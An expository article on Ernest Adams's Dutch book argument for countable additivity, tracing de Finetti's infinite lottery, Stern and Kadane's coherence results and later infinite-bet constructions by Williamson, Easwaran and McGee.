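# Ernest Adams's Dutch book argument for countable additivity

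## Betting prices, coherence and two kinds of additivity

Ernest Adams's Dutch book argument supports countable additivity, a rule for how a rational person's probabilities must add up when there are infinitely many possibilities. In *On Rational Betting Systems*, Adams (1962) argued that a person whose probabilities break this rule can lose money for certain through an infinite set of bets, each of which that person regards as fair. The argument opposes Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who made such betting arguments famous. De Finetti allowed only finitely many bets at a time, from which he could derive a weaker rule, finite additivity. He held that a rational person's probabilities need not satisfy any stronger rule.

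### Bets and balances

Adams and de Finetti both measure a person's degree of belief by that person's willingness to bet. An agent's betting price for an event A is the amount p at which the agent will either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A occurs and 0 if it does not. For example, someone who would either buy or sell a one-dollar bet on heads for 50 cents has a betting price of 0.5 for heads, and this number counts as their probability for heads. This definition is an idealisation because, as Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, it assumes that the agent's highest buying price equals their lowest selling price, and many real people leave a gap between the two. A bet is fair for an agent when its price equals the agent's betting price.

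Bets also come in different sizes. Write 1_A for the quantity that equals 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. If the agent buys S units of the bet on A at price p, the agent's balance, meaning the net gain or loss, is

S(1_A − p).

A negative S means the agent sells. An agent who sells two units on heads at 0.5 has S = −2, so loses 1 if the coin lands heads and gains 1 if it lands tails.

A package is a collection of bets taken together, and its balance is the sum of the separate balances, S₁(1_A₁ − p₁) + S₂(1_A₂ − p₂) + …. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, writes bets in this form and lets the sum have finitely many terms or an infinite sequence of them. De Finetti's definition admits only finite sums, and this restriction accounts for most of his disagreement with Adams.

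A Dutch book is a package of bets, each acceptable to the agent, whose balance is negative in every outcome. The name is bookmakers' slang, which Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955) brought into the literature on rational belief. A slightly stronger notion is a uniform loss, a loss of at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome. The two are equivalent for finite packages, because finitely many events can combine in only finitely many ways. The balance therefore takes only finitely many values, and if all of them are negative, one of them is the smallest loss. With an infinite package, the agent might lose 1/n in outcome n, so that every outcome brings a loss but the losses can be arbitrarily small. Stern and Kadane, in *Coherence of countably many bets* (2013), therefore call prices coherent for a stated class of packages if no package in that class produces a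 uniform loss.

### What finitely many bets can prove

Suppose only one horse can win a race. An agent has a betting price of 0.3 for horse A, 0.3 for horse B, and 0.7 for "A or B wins". The prices for A and B add up to only 0.6, so an opponent can exploit the difference by selling the agent the bet on "A or B" and buying the bets on A and B from the agent.

| Outcome | Agent buys "A or B" at 0.7 | Agent sells A at 0.3 | Agent sells B at 0.3 | Balance |
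|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B wins | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Neither wins | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The agent pays out 0.7, takes in 0.6, and is 0.1 down before the race starts. The race doesn't change this loss, because if the agent collects on "A or B", the agent must pay the same amount on the winning horse. Had the agent priced "A or B" at 0.5, the opponent would reverse every bet and the agent would again lose 0.1, so only a price of 0.6 avoids a sure loss.

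This is the betting case for finite additivity, the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B cannot both occur, and likewise for any finite number of mutually exclusive events. A single bet is enough to justify each of the other basic rules of probability. An agent who gives a price of 0.9 to an event that is sure to happen will sell a bet on it for 0.9 and must then pay out 1. An agent with a negative price for an event will pay someone to take a bet that can only cost the agent more.

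These recipes would do little to support the rules if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to a sure loss, as Hájek stresses. De Finetti's theorem shows that they are not. If an agent has prices for all the events in a field, the prices are coherent for finite packages if and only if they lie between 0 and 1, give the certain event the price 1, and are finitely additive. A field (some authors write "algebra") is a collection of events that contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. For instance, the sets of natural numbers that are finite or omit only finitely many numbers form a field. This field contains the set {n} for each even number n but not the set of all even numbers, which is allowed because a field need only contain the unions of finitely many of its members.

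If an agent's prices are finitely additive, no finite package of bets at those prices can guarantee the agent a loss. Any such package divides the possible outcomes into finitely many cases, and the agent's balance is constant within each case. The prices of these cases are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as weights in an average. The weighted average of 1_A is P(A), the price the agent paid, so every bet in the package averages zero, and so does the whole package. The balances therefore cannot all be negative, and in at least one case the agent breaks even or better. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, traces both directions of the theorem to a paper that de Finetti published in 1931. Philosophers writing in English more often credit this direction to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently of each other in 1955, as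 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* records. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) treats de Finetti's condition as an early version of the rule in finance that market prices should leave no opening for a riskless profit.

### The infinite rule

Countable additivity extends the sum to an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events:

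P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

On a field, the rule applies only when the infinite union "A₁ or A₂ or …" belongs to the field and so has a price. Finite additivity ensures that the probability of this union is at least the infinite sum, because the union is at least as probable as "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ" for every n. But if an agent's prices are merely finitely additive, meaning finitely but not countably additive, the probability of some infinite union exceeds the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

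Mathematicians mostly take countable additivity as an axiom. Given the other axioms in Kolmogorov's standard system, it is equivalent to his continuity condition. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, calls that condition indispensable for results such as the strong law of large numbers. For a coin tossed endlessly, this law says that the observed frequency of heads converges, with probability one, to the coin's true probability of heads. De Finetti had also relied on countable additivity. According to Regazzini, his doubts date from the second half of 1929, when he was working out the distribution of an integral as a limit of sums and realised that he had no justification for passing to the limit. In the paper that followed, he acknowledged that this problem undermined some of his own earlier theorems.

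### De Finetti's lottery

His best-known case against the axiom is a lottery with one ticket for each natural number. One ticket wins, and the agent considers every ticket equally likely to be the winner. What price should the agent set for a single ticket?

If the common price p were greater than 0, say 0.001, then by finite additivity the probability that the winning ticket is among the first 1,001 would be 1,001 × 0.001 = 1.001, which is impossible because it is more than 1. The same problem arises for any positive p, since np exceeds 1 when n is large enough. So p must be 0. But some ticket is certain to win, so the event "ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or …" has probability 1, while countable additivity would make that probability 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. The agent therefore cannot keep both the equal prices and countable additivity.

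The prices are nonetheless coherent for finite packages, and Regazzini gives a construction for finding a full set of them. The price of a set of tickets is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n tickets that belong to the set. The even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of ten get 1/10, any single ticket gets 0, and the set of all tickets gets 1. For some sets this limit does not exist. The share of numbers whose first digit is 1, for example, keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. But de Finetti had proved that anyone with coherent prices for some events can extend them coherently to any larger collection, so prices for these sets exist too. As Adams points out, an opponent who could bet on every ticket at once could inflict a sure loss, but no finite package of bets can do so.

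De Finetti thought the fault lay with countable additivity. If the ticket probabilities add up to 1, then adding them one by one must eventually bring the total above 99%, so some finite batch of tickets carries more than 99% of the probability and the infinitely many others share less than 1%. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) quotes him as saying that the agent has to "assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events". An agent who sees no difference between the tickets has no reason to favour any particular batch, but must favour one anyway. De Finetti found it strange that a supposedly formal rule, which should only catch opinions that conflict with one another, would force a lopsided opinion on someone who is indifferent.

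The comparison with other lotteries supports his case. Nobody objects to equal probabilities for a thousand tickets, or to a uniform distribution over the points between 0 and 1. Each of those points also has probability 0, but there are too many to list in a sequence, so countable additivity does not require adding up their probabilities. It forbids equal probabilities only in the case in between, an infinite lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

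Indifference also has odd consequences, however. If every ticket has probability 0, so does every finite batch, and for any number, the agent gives probability 1 to the winning number being larger. Howson, who thinks that the lottery should be inadmissible after all, does not count its exclusion as a loss. Bartha objects that a price of 0 looks too low, because a bet on a ticket would then cost nothing and might pay off. Both points are uncomfortable for de Finetti, but neither gives an opponent a finite set of bets that guarantees a profit, which is the only test he recognised.

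The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet raised a different objection in an exchange of open letters with de Finetti in 1930. He first suggested making countable additivity part of the definition of probability, as the founders of measure theory had done for length and area, and saying that the events in de Finetti's examples have no determinate probability. De Finetti answered that "probability" already has a meaning, so its properties must be proved rather than adopted by convention. Fréchet then offered a proof from frequencies. In any run of n draws, the proportions of draws won by ticket 1, ticket 2 and so on add up to 1. He argued that probabilities are what these proportions measure, so they should add up to 1 as well.

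De Finetti replied that the sum of the limits need not equal the limit of the sums, as his lottery shows. If someone repeats the draw n times, the agent is practically certain that all n winning numbers will differ. Each of them then has a frequency of 1/n, and every other ticket has a frequency of 0. The frequencies always add up to 1, yet each ticket's frequency shrinks towards 0 as the draws go on. Fréchet's proof therefore seems to fail, since it works only for someone who has already excluded the lottery.

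De Finetti's demand in that exchange was that anyone who wants countable additivity should derive it from a stated conception of probability. Adams's argument is a derivation of just this sort, and it starts from de Finetti's own betting prices. (De Finetti regarded the infinite version as circular.)

### Permission, obligation and machines

Weak uniformity, the claim that a rational agent may give every ticket in the lottery the same probability, is easily confused with strong uniformity, the claim that an agent with no information about the draw must do so. Jon Williamson argued against strong uniformity in *Countable Additivity and Subjective Probability* (1999). Bartha finds the argument convincing and likewise concentrates on whether equal probabilities are permissible.

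De Finetti needs only the claim that a rational agent may hold the tickets equally likely. If even one may, countable additivity is not a requirement of rationality, however many other agents satisfy it. This permission also fits his general outlook better than an obligation would, since he counted every coherent set of prices as admissible and would have accepted an agent who favoured the low numbers. Adams's conclusion rules out both the permission and the obligation. The dispute therefore does not depend on whether ignorance obliges people to spread their belief evenly. The meaning of "evenly" is also less definite here than it sounds, because it can depend on the order in which the tickets are listed. If the order is 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, the construction that gave the even numbers a probability of 1/2 now gives them 1/3, although each ticket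 still has probability 0.

Stephen Spielman objected in 1977 that the lottery could not take place, because no mechanism selects a natural number without bias. Howson and Peter Urbach made the same point in 1993, arguing that any actual process would favour the "front end" of the sequence. Williamson replied that this objection concerns physical chance, whereas the dispute is about belief. An agent can be indifferent between tickets without supposing that some device makes them equally likely to be drawn.

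Bartha supports the reply with an example of two coins that look alike. One lands heads with probability 0.9, the other lands tails with probability 0.9, and somebody picks one at random. The agent knows the chosen coin is biased but should still give heads a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Similarly, for every machine that favours ticket m over ticket n, there is a possible machine that favours n over m to the same degree, and an agent who does not know which machine is in use may balance one against the other.

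The coin example shows that an agent can know the mechanism is biased and still have even-handed beliefs. It does not establish equal probabilities in the lottery, and Bartha concedes that the appeal to unknown machines only moves the disagreement from tickets to machines. Suppose that machine N picks evenly among tickets 1 to N, and that the agent has no idea which machine is running. The probability of ticket 5 exceeds that of ticket 6 by one fifth of the probability that machine 5 is in use, and the same pattern holds for every other pair of consecutive tickets. The tickets can be equally probable only if every machine has probability 0, which is de Finetti's lottery again with machines in place of tickets. Anyone who accepts or rejects that state of mind about machines will do the same about tickets, so Spielman's objection does not change the case for or against weak uniformity.

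## Adams's argument and its proof

*On Rational Betting Systems* appeared in two parts in volume 6 of the *Archiv für mathematische Logik und Grundlagenforschung* (pages 7–29 and 112–128). The volume is dated 1962, but the journal's listing for issue 3–4 dates the second part to April 1964, which is why Williamson cites the paper under that year. Stern and Kadane state Adams's condition on infinite packages and the result about countable additivity for agents who will both buy and sell.

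### The condition on infinite packages

Some infinite packages have no balance. Stern and Kadane give the example of buying one unit on an event at every odd step and selling one at every even step. Suppose the event is a coin landing heads and the price is 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the running balance alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever, so nobody could say whether the agent has won or lost.

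Adams therefore admits an infinite package only if its gains and losses add up properly. Write αᵢ for the number of units in the i-th bet, again negative when the agent sells. The condition is that in every outcome

|α₁(1_A₁ − P(A₁))| + |α₂(1_A₂ − P(A₂))| + … is finite.

In other words, the amounts the agent wins or loses on each bet, ignoring their signs, must have a finite sum whatever happens. This is absolute convergence, applied to each outcome separately, and it ensures that the balance does not depend on the order in which the agent and the opponent settle the bets. The package in which the agent endlessly buys and sells heads fails this condition because every step adds another 0.5 to the sum.

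The condition restricts what each bet wins or loses, but not what the bets cost. An agent could buy infinitely many bets on an event that is certain to happen, at a price of 1 each. The bets would cost an infinite amount in total, but the package would qualify because each bet returns exactly what it cost. Other authors use different conditions, some of which allow packages that Adams's excludes.

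### The proof

The argument needs four premises.

1. The agent will buy or sell one unit on any event at the agent's betting price for it.
2. The agent's prices are finitely additive and lie between 0 and 1.
3. An agent who accepts every bet in a package accepts the whole package, provided that it meets Adams's condition.
4. It is irrational to accept a package that loses in every outcome.

De Finetti could accept nearly all of this argument. He starts from the same betting prices, and he can derive the second premise from finite Dutch books. But he would accept the third premise only for finite packages.

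Suppose that the agent violates countable additivity. Then there are mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, … and a union A = "A₁ or A₂ or …", all with prices, such that P(A) differs from P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. Finite additivity guarantees that P(A) is at least as large as this sum, so P(A) must be larger. The agent therefore charges too little for bets on the individual events or pays too much for a bet on A.

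The opponent sells the agent one unit on A and buys one unit on every Aᵢ from the agent. The agent's balance is

(1_A − P(A)) − (1_A₁ − P(A₁)) − (1_A₂ − P(A₂)) − ….

This package meets Adams's condition. The bet on A contributes at most 1 to the total of absolute values, and each sale contributes at most 1_Aᵢ + P(Aᵢ). The terms 1_Aᵢ add up to at most 1, because no two of the events can occur together, and the prices P(Aᵢ) add up to at most P(A), which is at most 1. The total is therefore at most 3.

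If A does not occur, none of its parts occurs, and no bet pays anything. If A does occur, exactly one of its parts occurs, so the agent collects 1 on A and pays 1 on that part. Either way the payments cancel, and the balance is

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … − P(A),

a negative number that is the same in every outcome. It is the same book as in the horse race, with infinitely many horses.

Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence*, says in an aside that the betting argument for additivity "works just as well for countable as for finite additivity", and cites Adams. Skyrms follows Frank Ramsey in treating the cunning opponent as a dramatic device. On this view, the agent's real fault is putting two values on the same arrangement. A bet on A pays exactly what the bets on all its parts pay together, in every outcome, yet the agent values the first at P(A) and the second at less. This reading relies less on the opponent,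 but it still requires the value of infinitely many bets to be the sum of their separate values. Skyrms argues for that only for two bets at a time.

### Two lotteries

Suppose someone draws a natural number by first tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, they toss again until the next head, and the number drawn is the number of further tosses. If it lands tails, they use de Finetti's lottery. Ticket i has probability 1/2ⁱ after heads and 0 after tails, so the agent's price for it is 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. These prices (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to 1/2, but the price for "some ticket wins" is 1, because some ticket is certain to win.

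The agent pays 1 for the bet that some ticket wins and takes in 1/2 from selling bets on the individual tickets, which leaves a loss of 1/2. After the draw, the agent collects 1 on the first bet and pays out 1 on the winning ticket, so the loss remains 1/2. The outcome can differ if the opponent buys bets on only the first n tickets.

| Tickets on which the agent sells a bet | Agent takes in | Balance if one of these tickets wins | Balance if another ticket wins |
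|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| First 2 | 0.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| First 10 | 0.4995 | −0.5005 | +0.4995 |
| All | 0.5 | −0.5 | cannot happen |

The agent still makes a profit if a later ticket wins, however many tickets the finite package covers, and the agent's probability for such a win never falls below 1/2. The profitable outcomes disappear only when the package covers every ticket.

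In de Finetti's lottery, a bet on each ticket has a price of 0. The agent pays 1 for the bet that some ticket wins and gives away a bet on every ticket. The loss is 1, the largest that this package can produce. If the agent gives away bets on only the first n tickets, the agent breaks even unless one of them wins, and the agent's probability for that is 0. So an agent who considers only the finite packages finds no reason to reject any of them.

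In both lotteries, the agent's loss comes entirely from the sales. The bet on "some ticket wins" doesn't change the loss, because an agent who pays 1 for it is sure to get 1 back. That bet is necessary only when A might not occur.

### Agents who can only back events

The proof has the agent selling bets, but a version of it covers agents who can only back events, meaning that they buy bets and never sell them. Backing "not Aᵢ" comes to the same thing as selling Aᵢ, if the agent's price for "not Aᵢ" is 1 − P(Aᵢ). The bet pays 1 − 1_Aᵢ, so its balance is

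(1 − 1_Aᵢ) − (1 − P(Aᵢ)) = P(Aᵢ) − 1_Aᵢ,

exactly what the agent would have made by selling Aᵢ. The opponent can therefore replace every sale with a bet on the complement, and the sure loss stays the same. In de Finetti's lottery, the agent would back "ticket 1 does not win" at a price of 1, "ticket 2 does not win" at a price of 1, and so on. Every bet but one returns the agent's money.

The total price in this version is infinite, as it is in the coin-toss lottery, where the prices of the complements are 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. Adams's condition still admits both packages because it depends only on what each bet wins or loses. Requiring a finite total price would exclude them but still admit the corresponding packages of sales, which have the same balance in every outcome.

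For an agent who buys bets but never sells them, it is a substantive assumption that the prices for A and "not A" add up to 1. If they add up to only 0.9, an opponent could profit from the gap only by buying both bets from the agent, who doesn't sell. Suppose the agent in de Finetti's lottery will pay only 0.99 for each bet of the form "ticket i does not win". The agent then loses 0.99 on the winning ticket and gains 0.01 on each of the infinitely many others, so the package no longer produces a loss. For agents who only buy, then, the argument establishes countable additivity only with an added rule about the prices of complements, which the threat of a sure loss does not justify.

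### Sure loss, uniform loss and the converse

Adams's package produces a uniform loss, since the agent loses the same positive amount in every outcome. Adams also considered a weaker fault, calling prices irrational if some admitted package loses in every outcome, whether or not the losses have a minimum size. De Finetti's lottery allows a package whose losses have no minimum. If the agent sells 1/n units on ticket n at a price of 0, for every n, the agent loses 1/n when ticket n wins.

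Could prices be irrational in this sense and yet safe from any uniform loss? Adams left open which condition on prices in a field is equivalent to not being irrational. By the argument above, countable additivity is necessary. If it were not also sufficient, agents who obeyed it might still be open to sure losses, which is the worry Hájek raised about finite Dutch books.

Stern and Kadane answered the question fifty years later by proving that countable additivity is sufficient. If an agent's prices are countably additive, every package that meets Adams's condition has an expected balance of 0.

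Write pᵢ for P(Aᵢ) and fix any one outcome. In that outcome, |1_Aᵢ − pᵢ| is either pᵢ or 1 − pᵢ, so it is at least as large as the smaller of the two. Its expected value is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

which is at most twice the smaller of the two. Multiply by |αᵢ| and add up over all the bets. The expected total of absolute gains and losses is then at most twice the total in the fixed outcome, and Adams's condition makes that total finite. When the expected total is finite, Fubini's theorem, a standard result about exchanging sums and averages, allows one to work out the expected balance of the package bet by bet. Each bet at the agent's betting price has an expected balance of 0, so the package does too.

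A balance that is negative in every outcome cannot have an expected value of 0 if the prices are countably additive. Every outcome belongs to at least one of the events "the loss is more than 1", "the loss is more than 1/2", "the loss is more than 1/3" and so on. If all of these had probability 0, countable additivity would give probability 0 to their union, which is certain. So at least one of them has positive probability, which makes the expected balance negative. An agent is therefore open to both kinds of loss if their prices are only finitely additive, and to neither if they are countably additive. A single package can produce one kind of loss without the other, as the sales of 1/n units do, but on a field the two tests rule out the same prices.

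Both halves of this proof fail in de Finetti's lottery. Each sale of a ticket at 0 has an expected balance of 0, but the package of all the sales is certain to lose 1, so calculating the expectation bet by bet gives the wrong answer. The package with losses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has an expected balance of 0 for this agent, because for any positive amount, the agent is certain that the loss will be smaller.

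The equivalence also depends on the agent's having prices for a whole field of events. Stern and Kadane describe an agent who prices only a few events about a point between 0 and 1: that it lies below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on. The prices are 1/2 + δ, 1/3 + δ, 1/4 + δ and so on, for some small positive δ. Take δ = 0.1. No point lies below all these fractions, so countably additive prices would have to shrink to 0, but these never fall below 0.1. Still, no package that meets Adams's condition produces a uniform loss. If the point turns out to be above 1/2, every bet in the package pays nothing and has a price of at least 0.1 per unit, so the package can meet the condition only if its total number of units is finite. All but finitely many of the bets then make a negligible difference. If the infinite package produced a uniform loss, some finite part of it would therefore produce a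 sure loss, which is impossible at these prices.

The agent is safe only because it has no prices for the gaps. Once it also prices "between 1/3 and 1/2", "between 1/4 and 1/3" and so on, finite additivity sets those prices at 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They sum to 1/2, but the agent's price for "below 1/2" is 0.6, so the agent loses 0.1 to Adams's package. This can't happen with finite packages, because de Finetti's result on extending coherent prices shows that an agent safe from them can always price more propositions and remain safe.

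### Uncountable sets and favourable prices

Williamson's 1999 version of the argument uses a partition, a set of mutually exclusive events one of which must occur. Williamson allows only packages of bets whose total price, counting sales as well as purchases, is finite. If the prices of the events in the partition add up to less than 1, the opponent buys a one-unit bet on each event from the agent, who takes in less than 1 and must pay out 1. If they add up to more than 1, then the prices of some finite number of the events also add up to more than 1, and the opponent sells the agent bets on those events. Easwaran restates this argument in *Why Countable Additivity?* and points out a consequence that Williamson did not mention.

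If the prices add up to exactly 1, the agent is safe from a sure loss. The agent's net price for the package is then an average of the stakes, weighted by the betting prices. At least one stake must be as large as this average, so the agent does not lose if the event with that stake occurs.

This reasoning does not require the events to form a sequence. Under the uniform distribution over the points between 0 and 1, each point has a price of 0. The opponent acquires a bet on every point for a total price of 0, which meets Williamson's condition, and is certain to collect 1. His argument therefore supports full additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over any infinite set of mutually exclusive events, even an uncountable one. Full additivity requires some countable set of possibilities, meaning one that a sequence can list, to have probability 1. It therefore rules out both de Finetti's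 lottery and the uniform distribution, and hardly anyone is willing to give up the latter. Critics of countable additivity conclude that its defenders have stopped at an arbitrary point, and that anyone who rejects the argument for uncountable sets should also reject it for sequences.

Easwaran's reply uses a suggestion that Skyrms made in 1992. In both of the books just described, the agent sells bets for 0. The agent can gain nothing from such a sale and might lose 1, so an agent could reasonably decline it. Suppose that agents have to accept a bet only when its price is strictly better for them than their betting price. The opponent must then add a positive bonus, however small, to every bet.

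The opponent can afford this when the events form a sequence. Let the prices sum to 1 − ε, and let the opponent pay the agent a bonus of ε/3 on the first bet, ε/9 on the second, and ε/3ⁱ on the i-th. Since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, the bonuses cost ε/2 in total, and the agent still loses ε/2. In de Finetti's lottery, ε is 1, so the agent sells a bet on ticket 1 for 1/3, a bet on ticket 2 for 1/9, and so on. The agent regards each sale as clearly profitable but is certain to lose 1/2 overall.

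With uncountably many bets, the bonuses add up to infinity. If only finitely many bonuses were above 1/10, only finitely many above 1/100, and so on, one could list them all in a sequence, so there would be only countably many. So some threshold has infinitely many bonuses above it, and their sum is infinite.

If the opponent bets on only countably many of the points, some points carry no bet. When one of those comes up, the agent loses only if the agent's net payment for the package, S, is positive. To guarantee a loss at the other points, every stake must be smaller than S. But S is the sum of the stakes weighted by their prices, minus the bonuses. Since the prices add up to less than 1 and each stake is below S, S would have to be less than itself, which is a contradiction. Easwaran concludes that strictly favourable bets give a Dutch book argument for countable additivity and for nothing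 stronger, so it is not arbitrary to stop at countable additivity.

The change also strengthens the argument for sequences. Lopez-Wild distinguishes bets an agent is permitted to take, which include those at exactly the betting price, from bets an agent is required to take, which are only those at a better price. Adams's package consists of fair bets, so an agent could escape it by turning some down, which violates no requirement. With the bonuses added, the agent is required to accept every bet. The agent also can't refuse by appealing to Bartha's complaint that 0 looks too low a price for a ticket that might win, because the agent now receives something for each ticket.

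Unlike in a finite book, however, the bonuses have to shrink. Skyrms (1993) observes that an opponent with a finite Dutch book can pay the same small premium on each of the n bets, as long as the n premiums total less than the guaranteed profit. In the horse race, a premium of 0.01 on each of the three bets would reduce the agent's loss from 0.1 to 0.07. But the opponent cannot use Adams's package against an agent who insists on a premium of 0.01 for every ticket in de Finetti's lottery, because the premiums add up to infinity and the loss does not. Raising the stakes does not help, since the loss remains finite at any fixed stake. The argument therefore needs agents who will accept any improvement on their betting price, however tiny, on each of infinitely many bets.

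## Which infinite packages of bets may count

Adams's condition excludes some packages that have a balance in every outcome, so a defender of the argument has to explain why those packages should not count. A more permissive rule would admit any infinite package whose total price is finite and whose balance is finite in every outcome. Under that rule, almost everyone is open to a sure loss, including agents with countably additive prices.

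### Sums that depend on their order

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Let Eₙ be the event that the first tails comes on toss n, so the agent's price for Eₙ is 1/2ⁿ and a bet of 2ⁿ/n units on it costs 1/n. If the agent buys the bets on E₁, E₃, E₅ and so on, sells the bets on E₂, E₄, E₆ and so on, and takes them in numerical order, the total price is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … ≈ 0.693.

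If the agent makes the same purchases and sales in a different order, with two purchases before each sale, the total is

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … ≈ 1.040.

Mathematicians call such a sum conditionally convergent. It has a finite total only because the positive and negative terms offset each other, and rearranging them can change the total.

The opponent can profit from the difference by having the agent take on the package in the second order, for 1.040, and give it up in the first order, for 0.693, alternating between the two lists one bet at a time. Whichever toss brings the first tails, exactly two bets pay out, and their payoffs cancel. The agent therefore loses 0.347 in every outcome.

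Stern and Kadane show that the trick works whenever an agent gives positive probability to each of infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Their "system 3" contains every package whose price and balance both converge. They prove that an agent's prices on a field are coherent for these packages if and only if the prices are countably additive and the outcomes divide into finitely many atoms. An atom is an event with positive probability that can't be split into two events in the field that both have positive probability. If the agent is only betting on one roll of a die, each face with a positive price is an atom. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has no atoms, because any event with positive probability contains another with half its probability. An agent with finitely many atoms is safe because any package in system 3 then amounts to one bet on each atom.

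Limiting only the agent's final balance doesn't prevent a uniform loss. Beam considered two limits in *Unfair gambles in probability*, as Stern and Kadane report. The stricter one puts a single ceiling, the same for every outcome, on the sum of absolute gains and losses, whereas Adams requires only that this sum be finite in each outcome. With the ceiling in place, prices on a field are coherent exactly when they are countably additive. Beam worried that the ceiling was artificial, and tried requiring only that the balance converge and stay within fixed bounds. Under this weaker rule, even the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is open to a uniform loss, again by reordering a conditionally convergent price. The coin example shows why such bounds fail, since its final balance of −0.347 in every outcome satisfies any reasonable bound.

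Another remedy is to require the price to converge absolutely, as Williamson does. Stern and Kadane prove that if the balance also converges in every outcome, coherence on a field is again equivalent to countable additivity. This rule admits some packages that Adams excludes. For example, suppose a point is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and for each i the agent trades 1/i units on "the point lies below 1/i²", alternately selling and buying. The absolute prices are 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, which have a finite sum. But if the point is exactly 0, all the events occur, and the absolute gains and losses are nearly 1/i each, so their sum is infinite. Adams's condition therefore excludes the package because of a single outcome with probability 0.

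The opponent still has many packages to choose from when the price must converge absolutely. Stern and Kadane show that, for a countably additive agent, any quantity with expected value 0 is the balance of some admitted package, except perhaps on a set of outcomes with probability 0. So the agent's safety from a Dutch book is not due to a shortage of packages.

### McGee's coin-toss bets

Vann McGee's *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) raises a harder problem, because the agent expects to profit from every bet in the package. The coin is again fair, and the agent's prices are countably additive. Lopez-Wild presents the first three bets as follows.

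- Bet 1: the agent loses 1 if the first toss is heads and wins 3 if it is tails.
- Bet 2: the agent loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 2. Otherwise the bet is off.
- Bet 3: the agent loses 12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins 32 if it comes on toss 3. Otherwise the bet is off.

Their expected values are

Bet 1: 3 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 1

Bet 2: 12 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/2 = 1

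Bet 3: 32 × 1/8 − 12 × 1/4 = 1.

In general, bet n + 1 loses (n + 1)2ⁿ if the first tails comes on toss n and wins (n + 2)2ⁿ⁺¹ if it comes on toss n + 1. Its expected value is (n + 2) − (n + 1), which is again 1. But an agent who takes all the bets is certain to lose 1.

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | Balance of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
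| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −80 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

After ten bets, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of being up 11,263 and is otherwise down 1, for an average gain of 10. The eleventh bet cancels that prize and puts one more than twice as large on the next toss. A prize remains after any finite number of bets, but none remains in the complete package, because each later bet cancels the previous prize.

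An agent who insists on a fixed premium for every bet could escape Adams's package but not McGee's, because each of McGee's bets already offers an expected profit of 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, use a variant with smaller profits. Bet 1 wins 3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses 1 only if the coin never lands tails. Bet 2 loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses 10 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins 21 if it comes on toss 3. The expected profits are 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 2, but the package loses 1 in every outcome. With infinitely many bets and no limit on the payoffs, the sum of the expected values can differ from the expected value of the sum.

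### Is such a loss a sign of irrationality?

Richard Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) uses McGee's bets against arguments like Adams's. According to Lopez-Wild, Pettigrew grants that a merely finitely additive agent faces an infinite Dutch book of bets the agent is required to accept. But Pettigrew denies that this makes the agent irrational. McGee's bets also inflict a sure loss on someone who regards a coin as fair and its tosses as independent, and that person is surely not irrational. Pettigrew concludes that "being countably exploitable is no marker of irrationality".

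Arntzenius and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rejecting the Bet Agglomeration Principle, under which anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. Their counterexample to the corresponding principle for deals that don't involve chance is an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she therefore takes them all, she loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues recommend that someone choosing all at once should compare whole selections, and so might take some large finite number of pieces.

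They treat de Finetti's lottery in the same way. Like Easwaran, they sweeten the bet on each ticket by a shrinking amount, so that every bet looks favourable although the package is certain to lose. They advise the agent to accept finitely many of the bets and see no reason for the agent to change any probabilities.

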